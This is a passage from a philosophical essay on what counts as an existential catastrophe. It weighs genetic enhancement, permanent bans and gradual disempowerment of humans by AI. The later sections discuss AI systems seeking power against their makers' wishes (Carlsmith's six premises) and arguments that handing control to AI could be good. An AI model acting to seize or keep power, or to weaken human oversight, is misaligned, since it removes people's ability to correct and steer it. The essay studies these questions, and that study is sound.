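It is harder to judge a world in which nobody closes off any way of life, but after a thousand years no one can speak the other languages, play the old instruments or imagine wanting to. Scheffler points out that communities have to sustain traditions, so an option that nobody uses eventually disappears. But people who can still question their way of life can also invent new ones. As long as they keep that ability, the range of ways to live has shrunk but not permanently collapsed. The danger is that they lose the ability without noticing, since contented people seldom test whether they could live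 differently.

Torres notes that if only the process of dying out can be bad, there is nothing bad about everyone voluntarily deciding not to have children. A pluralist can agree that this decision wrongs nobody, but it would still cause an existential catastrophe under the criterion, because one generation's choice would prevent all later choices.

### A varied world without recognisable humans

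In another future, thousands of kinds of beings live across the solar system. Some have bodies built for the ocean under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa, some share their memories, and some spend centuries composing a single piece of music. They argue about how to live and often change their minds. None of them grows old or spends years raising a child, and nobody alive today would recognise any of them as human.

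This world has more forms of life than ours and at least as much choice. According to Kronfeldner, biology does not rule out calling its inhabitants human. But for a pluralist who follows Adams, it matters how they came to be there. If they are our descendants, and they inherited our sciences and traditions and changed them step by step, then the network of projects has continued and there has been no catastrophe.

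If an AI killed everyone and then designed these beings from scratch, the killing would have ended every way of life open to humanity. The new beings would be no more our heirs than the inhabitants of a distant planet, so their variety would not make up for the loss. The tolerant but murderous uploads have a better claim to be our heirs, because they would inherit the traditions of the person whose mind engineers copied, but no one would be left to continue everyone else's projects.

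Wallace gives a reason for concern even if the change is peaceful. Nearly all meaningful human activities depend on human limits. A marathon is an achievement because human legs get tired. If people changed these limits too much, the activities might seem to lose the value they have for people like us. Their descendants would probably have limits of their own and find achievements to match them, but those achievements would be different from ours.

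A pluralist should therefore ask whether anyone could still choose to live as humans do today. If so, human forms of life remain open, even if nobody takes them up. If not, the range of available forms of life has permanently lost the part that most people alive today care about most. Pluralists would consider this a grave loss but not an existential catastrophe, because the range as a whole would not have collapsed. Bioconservatives who think that nothing could compensate for the loss would call it an existential catastrophe.

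### Three objections

Critics can object that the criterion is empty unless it specifies which forms of life are worthwhile. A world could have variety because it contained ten thousand methods of torture, or ten thousand shapes of paperclip made by machines without feelings.

Scheffler's account of valuing helps pluralists exclude paperclip-making machines. If a worthwhile form of life must contain things its members value, and valuing involves emotion, then machines that feel nothing do not have one. Torturers are harder to exclude because they may value what they do, but pluralists can exclude them on the grounds that their way of life depends on taking away their victims' power to choose. Kronfeldner also thinks that facts about typical human life can help establish what humans need to flourish, which might rule out some forms of life that harm only the people who live them.

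These limits involve judgements of value, so pluralism is not neutral. But a pluralist can set limits without ranking everything within them, and so can exclude the torture chamber without deciding whether a monk lives better than a surgeon. Some cases remain unclear, such as a person's free choice to spend a whole life in drugged contentment.

Another objection is that pluralists have to suppress anyone who believes that only one way of life is good. This would exclude many religious and political traditions, an odd result for a view that values variety. Pluralists can answer that they oppose certain actions and not the beliefs behind them. They can allow a church to teach that everyone else is mistaken and to try to convert the whole world. If it succeeds by persuasion, and its members' children can still leave, the outcome resembles the farming towns. Pluralists have to stop the church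 only if it tries to make its success irreversible, for example by altering children so that they cannot doubt.

This answer requires pluralists to refuse to make any faith permanent, even though someone who believes that people's souls depend on the true faith may care about that more than anything else. A community may be able to survive only by keeping its children ignorant of the alternatives. Pluralists can object to this for the children's sake, but it is not an existential catastrophe as long as the community cannot impose its way of life on everyone. Preventing any group from gaining that much power might take a strong world authority, which could itself close off the choices that people created it to protect.

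The last objection is that pluralism is itself a disputed ideal. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have asked whose values define existential risk, and the question applies to pluralists too. Kass could say that a world united in a good way of life is better than one of endless experiments, and many religious believers would agree.

Pluralists should admit that their ideal is disputed, but they can still give their opponents a reason to accept much of it. Bostrom imagines a completely reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, the future that seemed best could turn out to be dismally flawed. He argues that if we are deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims, we should preserve and improve our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. Bioconservatives and transhumanists can both accept this without giving up their own ideals, since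 whichever side is wrong will need a way to change course.

The argument from uncertainty will not persuade anyone who is already certain. It also supports keeping options open more than it supports variety. A uniform society with good libraries and open minds might keep most of its options, though people can judge a way of life better if they have seen someone live it. Pluralists also cannot keep every option open. Bostrom warns that people may discover a weapon that is easy to make and impossible to defend against, and that civilisation could not survive if everyone had access to it. Pluralists would have to rule out such access permanently to preserve the other options.

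## Human enhancement and a permanent ban on it

Genetic enhancement has at least three possible futures. In universal enhancement, every family chooses to edit its children's genes, until their descendants could not have children with anyone alive today. In divided enhancement, only some families do this, and after several centuries there are two populations, one much healthier, cleverer and longer-lived than the other. Under a permanent ban, a stable world authority forbids radical enhancement forever, while ordinary medicine continues and people live in peace.

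| Future | Bioconservative criterion | Transhumanist criterion | Pluralist criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal enhancement | A catastrophe if finitude or an undesigned birth is irreplaceable and gone for good | Not a catastrophe, if people change into something worthwhile | Not a catastrophe while the descendants live in varied ways and can change course |
| Divided enhancement | A catastrophe if equal standing is irreplaceable and the division ends it for good | Not a catastrophe, unless conflict ruins the future of the enhanced as well | Depends on whether the weaker population can choose how to live |
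| Permanent ban | Not a catastrophe, unless the authority alters people in order to control them | A catastrophe if posthuman lives would have held most of the future's value | Not a catastrophe, unless enforcement destroys other choices too |

### Verdicts on the three futures

No verdict on universal enhancement should depend on whether enhanced people could interbreed with us. If engineers rearranged people's chromosomes so that they could have children only with one another, but left their minds, bodies and lifespans unchanged, a bioconservative would have little reason to regret the change. Most bioconservatives would be far more troubled if people lived for a thousand years and navigated by sonar, even if those people could still have children with us.

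Whether bioconservatives should call this future a catastrophe depends on which feature of human nature they think matters. The descendants still take responsibility for what they do, which is what Jonas wanted to preserve. They have lost the undesigned beginning that Habermas defended, though a later generation could restore it by no longer designing its children. If they live for many centuries, they have also lost much of the finitude that Kass valued. Anyone who thinks that such a loss is permanent and that nothing could make up for it should call this future a catastrophe.

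For transhumanists, our enhanced descendants would have gained capacities beyond the human range and could gain more. But if every family chose the same placid temperament for its children and nobody ever wanted to explore again, humanity might never gain most of the capacities within its reach, and a transhumanist would have to call that a catastrophe.

A pluralist should ask how freely the families chose. If enhanced children get nearly all the good jobs, parents who refuse enhancement are choosing a hard life for their child, so all parents may end up choosing it even though many would have preferred that nobody did. This is unfair to those parents, but humanity as a whole still has many ways to live.

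Bioconservatives have reason to disagree about whether enhancing only some people would be worse than enhancing everyone. Kass and Agar should find it less bad, because the unenhanced would still grow old, raise children and live recognisably human lives. Fukuyama should find it worse, because his main fear is that superior beings will claim superior rights over everyone else. If the enhanced made their rule permanent, nobody would recognise all people as equals again.

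The transhumanist criterion does not require that people share the new capacities widely. If the enhanced flourish in large numbers, humanity has achieved much of its potential, even if everyone else lives in servitude. A transhumanist can call this a terrible injustice, and it would fall short of Bostrom's ideal of wide access, but it need not be an existential catastrophe. It becomes one if the division ruins the future for everybody. Bostrom warns in the 2013 paper that humanity might reach technological maturity with fractures that later split it into competing factions, which might be impossible to reunite. This would be a flawed realization. He doubts that war between the factions would last forever, since a treaty or a conquest would probably end it.

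For a pluralist, two free populations living side by side, one enhanced and one unenhanced, would offer more forms of life than exist today. If the enhanced owned the unenhanced, only the owners would keep their choices. The pluralist criterion doesn't specify how many people have to lose their choices before the range of lives open to humanity has collapsed. But if nearly everyone were enslaved and nobody could ever free them, a pluralist should call it a catastrophe.

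The permanent ban takes away nothing bioconservatives wanted to protect, but it denies transhumanists everything beyond the present human range. Pluralists lose one large class of possible lives, though they keep every kind that people live now, so they should see the ban as a grave loss but not a collapse.

Universal enhancement and the permanent ban are therefore closely parallel. In both, people live well and nobody dies violently, but one way of living is permanently ruled out. Bioconservatives and transhumanists reach opposite verdicts by the same reasoning, since each side thinks the future it opposes lacks something of great value and that nothing else in that future makes up for it. Kass fears that enhanced people would forget what they had lost, and a transhumanist could likewise say that people under the ban would never find out what they were missing.

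We know more about what would be lost through enhancement than through a ban. People have grown old and raised children, and they can say what is good about it. Nobody has lived a posthuman life, so the case against the ban depends more heavily on an estimate of how good such lives might be. The families in the first future also act by choice, while the authority in the second has to stop people who want to enhance themselves.

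### Bostrom on closing off change

Bostrom's argument in the 2013 paper follows from the broad view of humanity. If the boundary of a species has no value in itself, what matters is what people become, and some of the results might be very desirable. Permanently preventing every such change to human nature would deprive humanity of whatever those results were worth, and he concludes that this "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

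The conclusion applies only to permanently closing off every possibility of transforming human biology. A law against one kind of edit, or against all of them for a century, closes off much less. Bostrom also has reason to write "may", because a loss can be permanent and regrettable without amounting to most of the future's value.

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom imagines a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and uses surveillance or mind control to secure its government against rebellion. Humanity then never reaches a posthuman level, an outcome he calls a crunch. He adds that progress might stop even without a world government, because progress has stood still in many places for long periods. If an intolerant government took over after people had become posthuman and allowed only a small part of what was possible, he would call the outcome a shriek.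 He thought crunches much less likely than sudden extinction.

The ban would also have to last for ever, which is a demanding condition. In 2013, Bostrom pointed out that the longer humanity stays on a plateau, the more likely it is to leave it, either by reaching technological maturity or by collapsing. Ordinary governments have rivals, elections and rebellious young people, and none has lasted anything like a million years. In a note, however, Bostrom suggests that constant surveillance and chemical manipulation of people's brains might make a regime impossible to overthrow.

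That suggestion should alarm bioconservatives. If an authority drugged its subjects into obedience in order to protect human nature, it would damage their capacity for responsibility, and on Jonas's view that could be a catastrophe too. The suggestion should also alarm pluralists, because people who were watched and drugged could hardly revise their way of life. The most durable version of the ban could therefore be a catastrophe under all three criteria.

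### The treaty to preserve the human species

*Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) proposes a treaty against cloning people and altering the genes that children inherit. Under its draft Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species, states would forbid anyone to start a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm that someone had intentionally modified in a heritable way. No state could join with reservations.

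Annas and two other legal scholars base human rights on membership of a single species. Slavery and genocide are crimes against humanity because they concern everyone, whoever the victims are. The scholars argue that cloning and heritable genetic alteration are crimes against humanity "of a unique sort", because both can change the essence of humanity and so threaten the foundation of everyone's rights. They acknowledged that international law did not yet recognise any such crime and wanted the treaty to create two, one for cloning and one for altered embryos.

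Annas and colleagues also predict violence. Attempts to clone people would lead to attempts to make better children, and if these succeeded, a new species, posthumans, would emerge. Posthumans would probably regard ordinary humans as savages, fit for slavery or slaughter. Ordinary humans might see this coming and try to kill the posthumans first. Annas and colleagues therefore describe species-altering experiments as potential weapons of mass destruction.

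The scholars also argue that no scientist or company has the right to redesign humanity, so the decision belongs to a body that represents everyone on Earth, and the United Nations is the only candidate. Until such a body decides, they say, people who want to go ahead should have to show that the benefits are likely to outweigh the harm. Scientists can move their laboratories abroad, so only an international ban can place that burden of proof on them. The scholars think the danger to the first children would be enough to justify the treaty, since nobody can fully predict how genes interact.

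The argument from rights relies on essentialism, and cloning shows why that is a problem. Annas and colleagues say that cloning would change a fundamental human characteristic by making sexual reproduction optional. But a cloned child would have an ordinary human genome and human ancestors, and nobody should doubt that the child had human rights. If this "essence" can change without casting doubt on anyone's humanity, it is a poor foundation for rights.

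The prediction of violence is more persuasive, but it assumes that some people are enhanced and others are not. If everyone were enhanced, there would be no ordinary humans left to enslave. Annas and colleagues dismiss equal access as "pie in the sky" when fewer than one person in ten could get contemporary medical care. They may well be right that the rich would get enhancements first, but that supports demanding equal access, or waiting until it is possible, as much as it supports a permanent ban.

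The treaty that George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed against human cloning and inheritable genetic alterations would not be a permanent ban. They accept that cloning might save humanity if a disaster made everyone sterile, and a representative body could later decide to permit what the treaty forbids. Bostrom's argument against permanently ruling out change therefore does not apply to the treaty as they describe it. It would apply if a world authority took over the treaty and made repeal impossible.

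Another objection is that states would not keep to the ban. Annas and colleagues cite Gregory Stock, a defender of heritable modification, who argues that every country would have an economic reason to break the treaty and capture the market. States have struggled to agree even on cloning. France and Germany had proposed a UN treaty against it, but in November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend discussion for two years, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003).

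### Having a technology without using it

A society can lack a technology or decline to use it. The difference matters for whether it is stagnating, because Bostrom requires a mature civilisation only to be able to deploy its technologies "should it decide to do so". Three societies that never enhance anyone show what follows:

- A society without the science forbids research so thoroughly that its biologists could not learn to enhance people within any reasonable time. It never reaches maturity, so this is permanent stagnation and an existential catastrophe by definition.
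- A voting society knows how to enhance people, debates the matter in every generation, and always votes against it. Its technology is otherwise mature, so it is not stagnating.
- A captive society has the same knowledge, but an authority that nobody can overthrow forbids its use. It is arguably mature, though one could also say that the technology is not really available, because nobody is able to decide to use it.

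A transhumanist can call the captive society a catastrophe, as a flawed realization if it has reached technological maturity and as permanent stagnation if it has not.

The voting society is harder to condemn, because a flawed realization has to be irremediable and this society could change course at the next vote. The verdict might change if its customs became so strong that no one could seriously propose enhancement. It might also change if potential means expected value, as Greaves prefers. If it became practically certain that every future vote would go the same way, the expected value of posthuman lives would be close to zero, even though the law still allowed people to choose them.

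A bioconservative who persuades people not to enhance themselves, and leaves their grandchildren free to disagree, does not cause stagnation. On Bostrom's view, even a very long refusal might do little harm. The 2013 paper calls a delay of several million years brief, because what matters most is how well civilisation uses its resources over the lifetime of the universe. Transhumanists who want people alive today to become posthuman would object, since those people would die long before such a delay ended.

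The dispute returns over the long run, because bioconservatives need every generation to refuse radical enhancement. Suppose that each generation has a 1% chance of choosing it, and that nobody can undo it afterwards. The chance that a hundred generations all refuse is 0.99^100, or about 37%. After five hundred generations, it is less than 1%. Bioconservatives who think that enhancement would be a catastrophe therefore have a reason to take the choice away from later generations permanently, which is what transhumanists fear.

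### When no generation crosses a line

In universal enhancement, no parents have a child of a different species. Suppose that two people can have children together only if fewer than 1,000 edits separate their genomes, and that each generation adds 100 edits. Each generation is then only 100 edits away from its parents, but the tenth is 1,000 edits away from the people who began the process and could not have children with them.

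If the goods that Kass describes fade over ten generations, a bioconservative can say that they have gone without naming the year they disappeared. Latin turned into Italian just as gradually. Parents and children always understood each other, yet someone who speaks only Italian cannot follow a speech by Cicero. So even if no generation stopped being human, it doesn't follow that the tenth is human or that nothing has been lost.

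Gradual change is a greater problem for essentialists. If a being either has the human essence or lacks it, there must have been a first child without it, born to parents who had it and were almost identical to the child. Fukuyama could avoid this by allowing Factor X to come in degrees. But if human worth depends on Factor X, worth might then come in degrees too, which would undermine the equal worth he set out to defend.

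It is also unclear which event would be the catastrophe. Suppose that the bioconservatives are right and that each generation's changes destroy a fifth of the remaining value. No single step comes near the 50% or 90% that Greaves considers a large fraction, but 59% of the value is gone after four generations and 91% after eleven. It seems reasonable to treat the whole process as one event, as historians do with a long war.

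Alternatively, one could date the catastrophe to the moment when people could no longer turn back. This could come well before anyone lived very differently, if the first changes made the later ones unavoidable, or long afterwards, if descendants could still restore what had been lost. According to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that emerging molecular methods of reversing heritable edits challenge the case for prohibiting such edits. These methods would also weaken the claim that the loss is permanent, but only if later generations wanted to use them.

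Vagueness therefore makes the date of the catastrophe uncertain, but it refutes the bioconservative verdict only if that verdict relies on an all-or-nothing essence. It also makes the verdict hard to turn into law. The draft treaty solves this problem by forbidding every intentional heritable edit. This rule is clear, but it bans the repair of one fatal gene just as it bans the design of a new species. A ban on only "radical" enhancement would be too easy to evade, because families could reach a radical result through a series of small, legal steps.

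Even a total ban on enhancement would not preserve human nature over millions of years. Natural selection could produce a new species without genetic engineering, as in Torres's case of good extinction. To prevent this, the authority enforcing the ban might eventually have to edit people's genes, which it exists to forbid.

### Editing and selecting embryos today

All three futures are a long way off. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes, after trying to make the children of HIV-positive fathers resistant to the virus. The standard editing tool, CRISPR/Cas9, cuts both strands of DNA, and early human embryos repair such cuts badly, often losing part or all of a chromosome.

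Base editing is gentler because it changes a single letter of DNA and cuts only one strand. Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, used it on one gene that affects cholesterol and two that affect haemoglobin. In all 117 cells they examined from the edited embryos, the chromosomes that carry these genes were intact. When they injected the editor as a protein to change the cholesterol gene, 61% of the cells they sequenced had the intended change in both copies of the gene.

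Jerabek and colleagues conclude that clinical use of the method in reproduction "remains premature". Of the nine embryos they checked for differences between cells, seven had different versions of the cholesterol gene in different cells, so a test on a few cells could not show what the future child would inherit. When they aimed the editor at the haemoglobin genes, it also changed DNA at 11 of the 14 sites where they suspected it might make unintended changes, though it made almost no such errors with the cholesterol gene.

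In 2026, researchers at the University of Cambridge used base editing to switch off the gene NANOG in embryos to learn what it does in early development. They kept the embryos for no more than six and a half days. British law prohibits using such edits to prevent inherited disease in future children.

Companies are nevertheless preparing for a market in embryo editing. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York firm that hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Embryo selection is already on sale. According to The New York Times (2026), Nucleus Genomics screens IVF embryos for thousands of genetic disorders, estimates their risk of conditions such as heart disease and diabetes, and will support the next stage of the base-editing research at Columbia University.

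Selection only chooses among embryos a couple already has, so it adds no new genes to the human population. Editing could, but the US National Academies of Sciences recommends considering only variants that are natural and common. As Jerabek and colleagues point out, neither of their edits would qualify. A country that followed this recommendation would give some children genes that many other people already have. This could produce unusual combinations of genes, but not senses that no human has ever had.

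Universal enhancement would require scientists to know which genetic changes create such abilities and how to make many of them safely. Even then, ten generations would take about 250 years. Divided enhancement could begin sooner, because rich families are likely to buy new services first, but today's embryo screening is far from able to create a separate species.

The permanent ban is also a remote prospect, even though heritable editing is already illegal in much of the world. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) counts more than 50 countries with laws or regulations against it, including 29 that have ratified the Oviedo Convention, a binding treaty. But countries can repeal their laws, and no world authority can stop them. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) describes a medical journal article in which Lainie Friedman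 Ross and Emily Packard Dawson still call for enforceable international standards.

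## Gradual loss of human control to AI

Humanity could lose control of its future without anyone changing human biology. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step and finally irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. In the best-known account, published in 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues argue that this could happen without machines suddenly seizing power or conspiring against their makers. Companies, governments and individuals may hand over one task after another because AI does each better or more cheaply, until people can no longer change where society is heading.

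### How people lose their influence

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they would stop working if people were too badly neglected. An employer needs workers who are fit to work, and even a dictator needs soldiers. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

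Suppose a country's firms begin to replace their workers with AI. A firm that refuses pays more for slower work and loses its customers. As wages fall, people have less to spend, and producers pay less attention to what they want. The government comes to rely on taxing profits from AI instead of wages, so it has less reason to care what citizens think. People still vote, but ministers rely on AI for advice and to draft and apply the laws. AI also produces most of the news, songs and films, so it influences what voters want.

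*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government with states that depend on oil revenue, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. The Saudi government spends heavily on its citizens but does not let them elect a national parliament, so the comparison is better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would lose material comfort.

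In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with most of the argument but thinks taxes matter less than force. Ordinary people have some power because they can strike, rebel or stop working, and rulers who no longer need their labour can ignore all three.

Losses of human control in one system speed up losses in the others. Firms that profit from replacing people with AI can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising. This brings more favorable laws and public attitudes, which allow them to replace more people. Citizens may be unable to rely on the state to protect their incomes, because the same firms are putting pressure on it and AI gives governments new ways to influence what citizens believe.

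*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. Its evidence is that recommendation algorithms on social media radicalised political debate and weakened trust in institutions within about ten years. Even if that is right, legislators can still regulate social media, so nobody has permanently lost influence yet.

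People may also lose influence while they are still doing the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people working with AI assistants will compete with people working alone before AI competes independently. If the assisted workers are faster but their work reflects human values less faithfully, the economy could drift away from those values even if a human approves every document.

In the last stage, people control too few resources to change course, and perhaps too few to stay alive. A gradual loss of control could still happen quickly. Mowshowitz reports an estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that the process could take five to ten years, and thinks people could pass the point of no return sooner.

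The economist Tyler Cowen objected to the idea of humans losing control to AI by asking when they were ever in control. Mowshowitz replied that no single person or group was, but that human preferences, though weighted very unequally, have mostly determined what happened, and people could replace institutions that failed them badly enough. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly defines humanity's control as a collective ability to set and reset the goals that shape its future, since humanity has no central authority or agreed objectives. People used that ability when they abolished slavery and banned leaded petrol.

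Another critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress has not stopped so far, but people who are losing their jobs and influence have a strong motive to interrupt it. The scenario can happen only if they fail or try too late.

### From lost influence to catastrophe

These are all predictions about what people will be able to do. To conclude that the outcome is an existential catastrophe, one must also assume that a permanent loss of influence would destroy most of the value of humanity's future.

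Kulveit and colleagues argue that losing human influence would be a catastrophe mainly because of what would probably follow. Human flourishing takes a large share of the world's land, energy and food, and a society that people no longer control may use these for something else, so humans could die out. On almost every account of human nature, that would be a catastrophe because of the deaths, and the loss of influence would matter only as their cause. The argument is much less useful for judging a world where people have no influence but plenty to eat.

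*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint. It rates human agency from 0, where people have no meaningful influence, to 1, where their influence is strong. Permanent disempowerment requires both a low score and no realistic means of regaining influence. A country that lets AI run its hospitals for fifty years but can still take back control has delegated a task and is not permanently disempowered.

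Permanence alone does not make a loss of control an existential catastrophe. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reserves the term "strict" loss of control for harm from which no later action could enable society to recover, and uses Ord's concept of existential catastrophe to mark the boundary. But Ord's concept requires the destruction of humanity's potential, and an irreversible change can leave most of that potential intact, as the extinction of the dodo did.

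The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes the evaluative step a premise of its own. His argument concerns AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and seek it in ways their makers did not intend. It has six premises about the period up to 2070, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such capable, planning systems: 65%.
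2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered: 40%.
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

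The probabilities of the first five premises multiply to about 5.4%, and including the sixth lowers this only to 5.1%. Someone who gave the sixth premise a 50% probability would get 2.7%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith admits he had not thought much about the sixth premise. His 5% of doubt covers the possibility that AI systems would make a good future without us. He doubts that all sufficiently intelligent beings would come to want the same things because those things are right, as some people hope. His example is a program designed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, and would not lead it to discover that it ought to win or to reduce poverty. He gives more weight to the possibility that the AIs would be conscious and happy, or would partly share our aims.

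He also restricts the premise to *unintentional* disempowerment. Sharing power with AI, especially conscious and cooperative AI, may turn out to be right, but he wants people to choose it deliberately and with full knowledge. He denies that humans have a deep right to power over the systems they build. He thinks we should avoid losing control before we are mature enough to understand the alternatives and choose wisely among them.

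Carlsmith's 95% estimate therefore does not apply directly to gradual disempowerment. He is judging a world run by systems that took power against their makers' wishes, which is a reason to expect them to use it badly. In the gradual scenario, the systems may do exactly what each user asks. The outcome could still be unintentional in his sense, because people can choose each delegation without choosing the combined result.

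### Whether handing over to good AI would be a loss

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, challenges the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. In rough notes, he observes that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. An aligned AI, one that reliably pursues the aims people want it to have, could do better on all three counts, so refusing to hand decisions over to it could be a grave mistake. We do not let a ten-year-old make a country's big decisions, and he thinks it may one day be reasonable to see adult humans the same way.

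Davidson also doubts the prediction. If AI does all the work, income goes to the owners of the AI, who by default are human. What they buy will also influence the content of AI-made culture. Most people might lose their influence, but Davidson asks how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the AI companies would lose theirs if truthful AI advisers were warning them. He guesses that everyone being disempowered even though AI is aligned is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. When he tried to build the strongest case against his view, he found it more convincing than he had expected. Companies might stop selling AI that tells customers unwelcome truths, in which case nobody would hear the warning.

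Mowshowitz answers that owning an obedient AI does not keep anyone in charge. He argues that people will best achieve their goals by handing them to an AI and letting it act freely, and that anyone who insists on understanding each step will lose to rivals who do not. He accepts that a future outside human control need not be a disaster, but thinks a good one would be very hard to bring about, and harder still if people lost control by accident.

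One of Kulveit's co-authors replies more tentatively that even if everybody had a perfectly loyal AI representative, the representatives might fail to solve problems that require cooperation. For example, states in an arms race could each send a brilliant AI diplomat, and the diplomats might still find no agreement they all trusted. The co-author compares humans with monkeys whose forest borders a city. Some people in the city sincerely speak up for the monkeys, but others want the land and create more wealth, so the monkeys eventually have to sell. The co-author is unsure, and says it depends on whether cooperation becomes easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

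These replies mostly concern whether the AI would keep serving people. They don't answer Davidson's evaluative point that if the AI served people better than they could serve themselves, a critic would have to explain what was missing.

The answer may depend partly on how people use AI. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post distinguishes AI that works like prosthetic legs from AI that works like a sedan chair. Someone with prosthetic legs still does the walking, while a passenger in a sedan chair is carried and may arrive sooner. Davidson can say that both travellers get where they want to go, but Kass would reply that walking is part of what makes the journey worthwhile.

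In *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, Fukuyama also treats giving machines too much authority as an existential threat. In an essay for Persuasion, he writes that every organisation has to delegate and risks losing control when it does, because nobody can maximise both an agent's freedom and central control. His earlier objection to transhumanism was that people would alter the human essence, whereas in this case they would keep it but stop using it to govern themselves.

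### Four versions of the handover

Much of this disagreement comes from imagining different futures. In each of the following, AI runs the farms, courts and laboratories and nobody goes hungry:

- **Wards.** Humans live long and comfortably but decide nothing. AI systems choose their homes, work and schooling, and no request can change this.
- **Custodians.** Wise AI systems govern in everyone's interest and would return power if people asked for it.
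- **AI citizens.** Conscious AI persons govern themselves and outnumber humans a thousand to one. Every person, human or AI, has one vote.
- **Oligarchs.** A dozen humans command all the AI systems for good, and everyone else lives on what they choose to give.

Bioconservatives would disagree about whether the future of **the wards** is a catastrophe. Jonas should call it one, because people who make no decisions are not responsible for anything. Kass should agree, since the wards' contentment no longer comes from activity they could recognise as their own. But Annas and colleagues' case against altering the species does not apply, because nobody has cloned the wards or edited their genes. Those who base human worth on God's love would say that the wards keep their full dignity and that the AI systems' makers wronged them by building such a world.

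If the wards could still marry, bring up children and write songs as they pleased, Kass would have far fewer objections, and the capacity for responsibility would survive in families. A pluralist would judge the arrangement by what the wards can change. When AI assigns every life, no other form of life is open and nobody can revise the arrangement, so it is a catastrophe by the pluralist criterion. Another commenter on Mowshowitz's post calls a future in which humans live like housecats "okayish", but mainly because the likely alternative is extinction, like the dodo's.

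Transhumanists would first ask what the AI systems are like and what they allow the humans in their care to become. If the systems feel nothing and keep humans at their present limits, most of the future's possible value is lost. If the systems are conscious and flourishing, Shiller could count the future as a success whatever happened to the humans. Even then, Bostrom's essays support the objection that people would have lost the freedom to explore other ways of living for themselves.

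**The custodians** are close to what Davidson hopes for. Because the custodians would return power, people have not permanently lost it, so pluralists and most transhumanists should not call this an existential catastrophe. Bioconservatives could again disagree with one another. Jonas might be satisfied, because people remain answerable for leaving the custodians in place. Kass could object that people no longer live a life of serious activity, even though they still have a right to one.

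The promise to return power matters only if people can use it. They have to know they may ask for power back, agree among themselves to ask, and be able to run the farms and courts afterwards. After ten generations without human engineers or judges, taking power back could mean famine, and the custodians would effectively be permanent. Wise custodians would therefore need to keep people practised in these jobs, even if that were less efficient. They could do so only if they had no ruthless competitors, a condition Mowshowitz doubts anyone can secure.

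In the case of **the AI citizens**, whether humanity has lost control depends on what "humanity" means. *Homo sapiens* has lost control permanently, since humans can never win a vote against the AIs. Under Bostrom's and Greaves's definitions, however, the AI citizens count as humanity because they are intelligent and conscious life from Earth, so humanity in this broad sense still governs itself. Those who welcome AI successors would call this a triumph. Transhumanists who want present people carried forward would ask whether humans could join the new citizens as equals, and whether the AIs value anything they inherited from humans.

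On Agar's account, humans may regard the same future as a terrible loss by their own standards. Fukuyama grounds equal rights in a shared human essence, so he has no obvious reason to give the AIs a vote. A pluralist would say that many forms of life remain open if the human minority can keep its schools, land and customs, and experiment with new ones. But if the majority can abolish them whenever it likes, humans depend on its goodwill, as small nations inside large states often have.

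Insisting on human control would be hard to justify in this case. Carlsmith thinks sophisticated AI systems may have just claims to political rights and autonomy. If they are persons, keeping humans in charge means that one person in a thousand rules the rest. The prospect of being so outnumbered is a reason to think carefully before creating such citizens, but it does little to justify subjecting them to human rule once they exist.

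**The oligarchs** have not lost control to AI. Davidson considers this kind of outcome much more likely than one in which everyone is disempowered. A pluralist should call it a catastrophe, because only a dozen people can choose how anyone lives. So should Fukuyama, if he thinks nothing could make up for permanently losing equal standing. Jonas's minimum condition still holds, since a few people remain responsible for an enormous amount, but it would be strange to call this a success for human responsibility. For transhumanists, as with divided enhancement, the injustice need not be an existential catastrophe, provided the oligarchs let enough people become posthuman and flourish.

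A third commenter on the post took the case further by imagining a random billionaire who seizes the Earth, kills almost everyone except a few ideological allies, and then lives a very rich life as an upload with obedient AIs. The commenter held that humanity's potential would be "technically fulfilled", because potential does not depend on which values the surviving humans have. On this view, the concept of existential catastrophe is workable only if such a catastrophe defeats everyone's goals, whatever they are. Someone replied that the idea was disgusting and that such a world would be a terrible impoverishment of human diversity and values.

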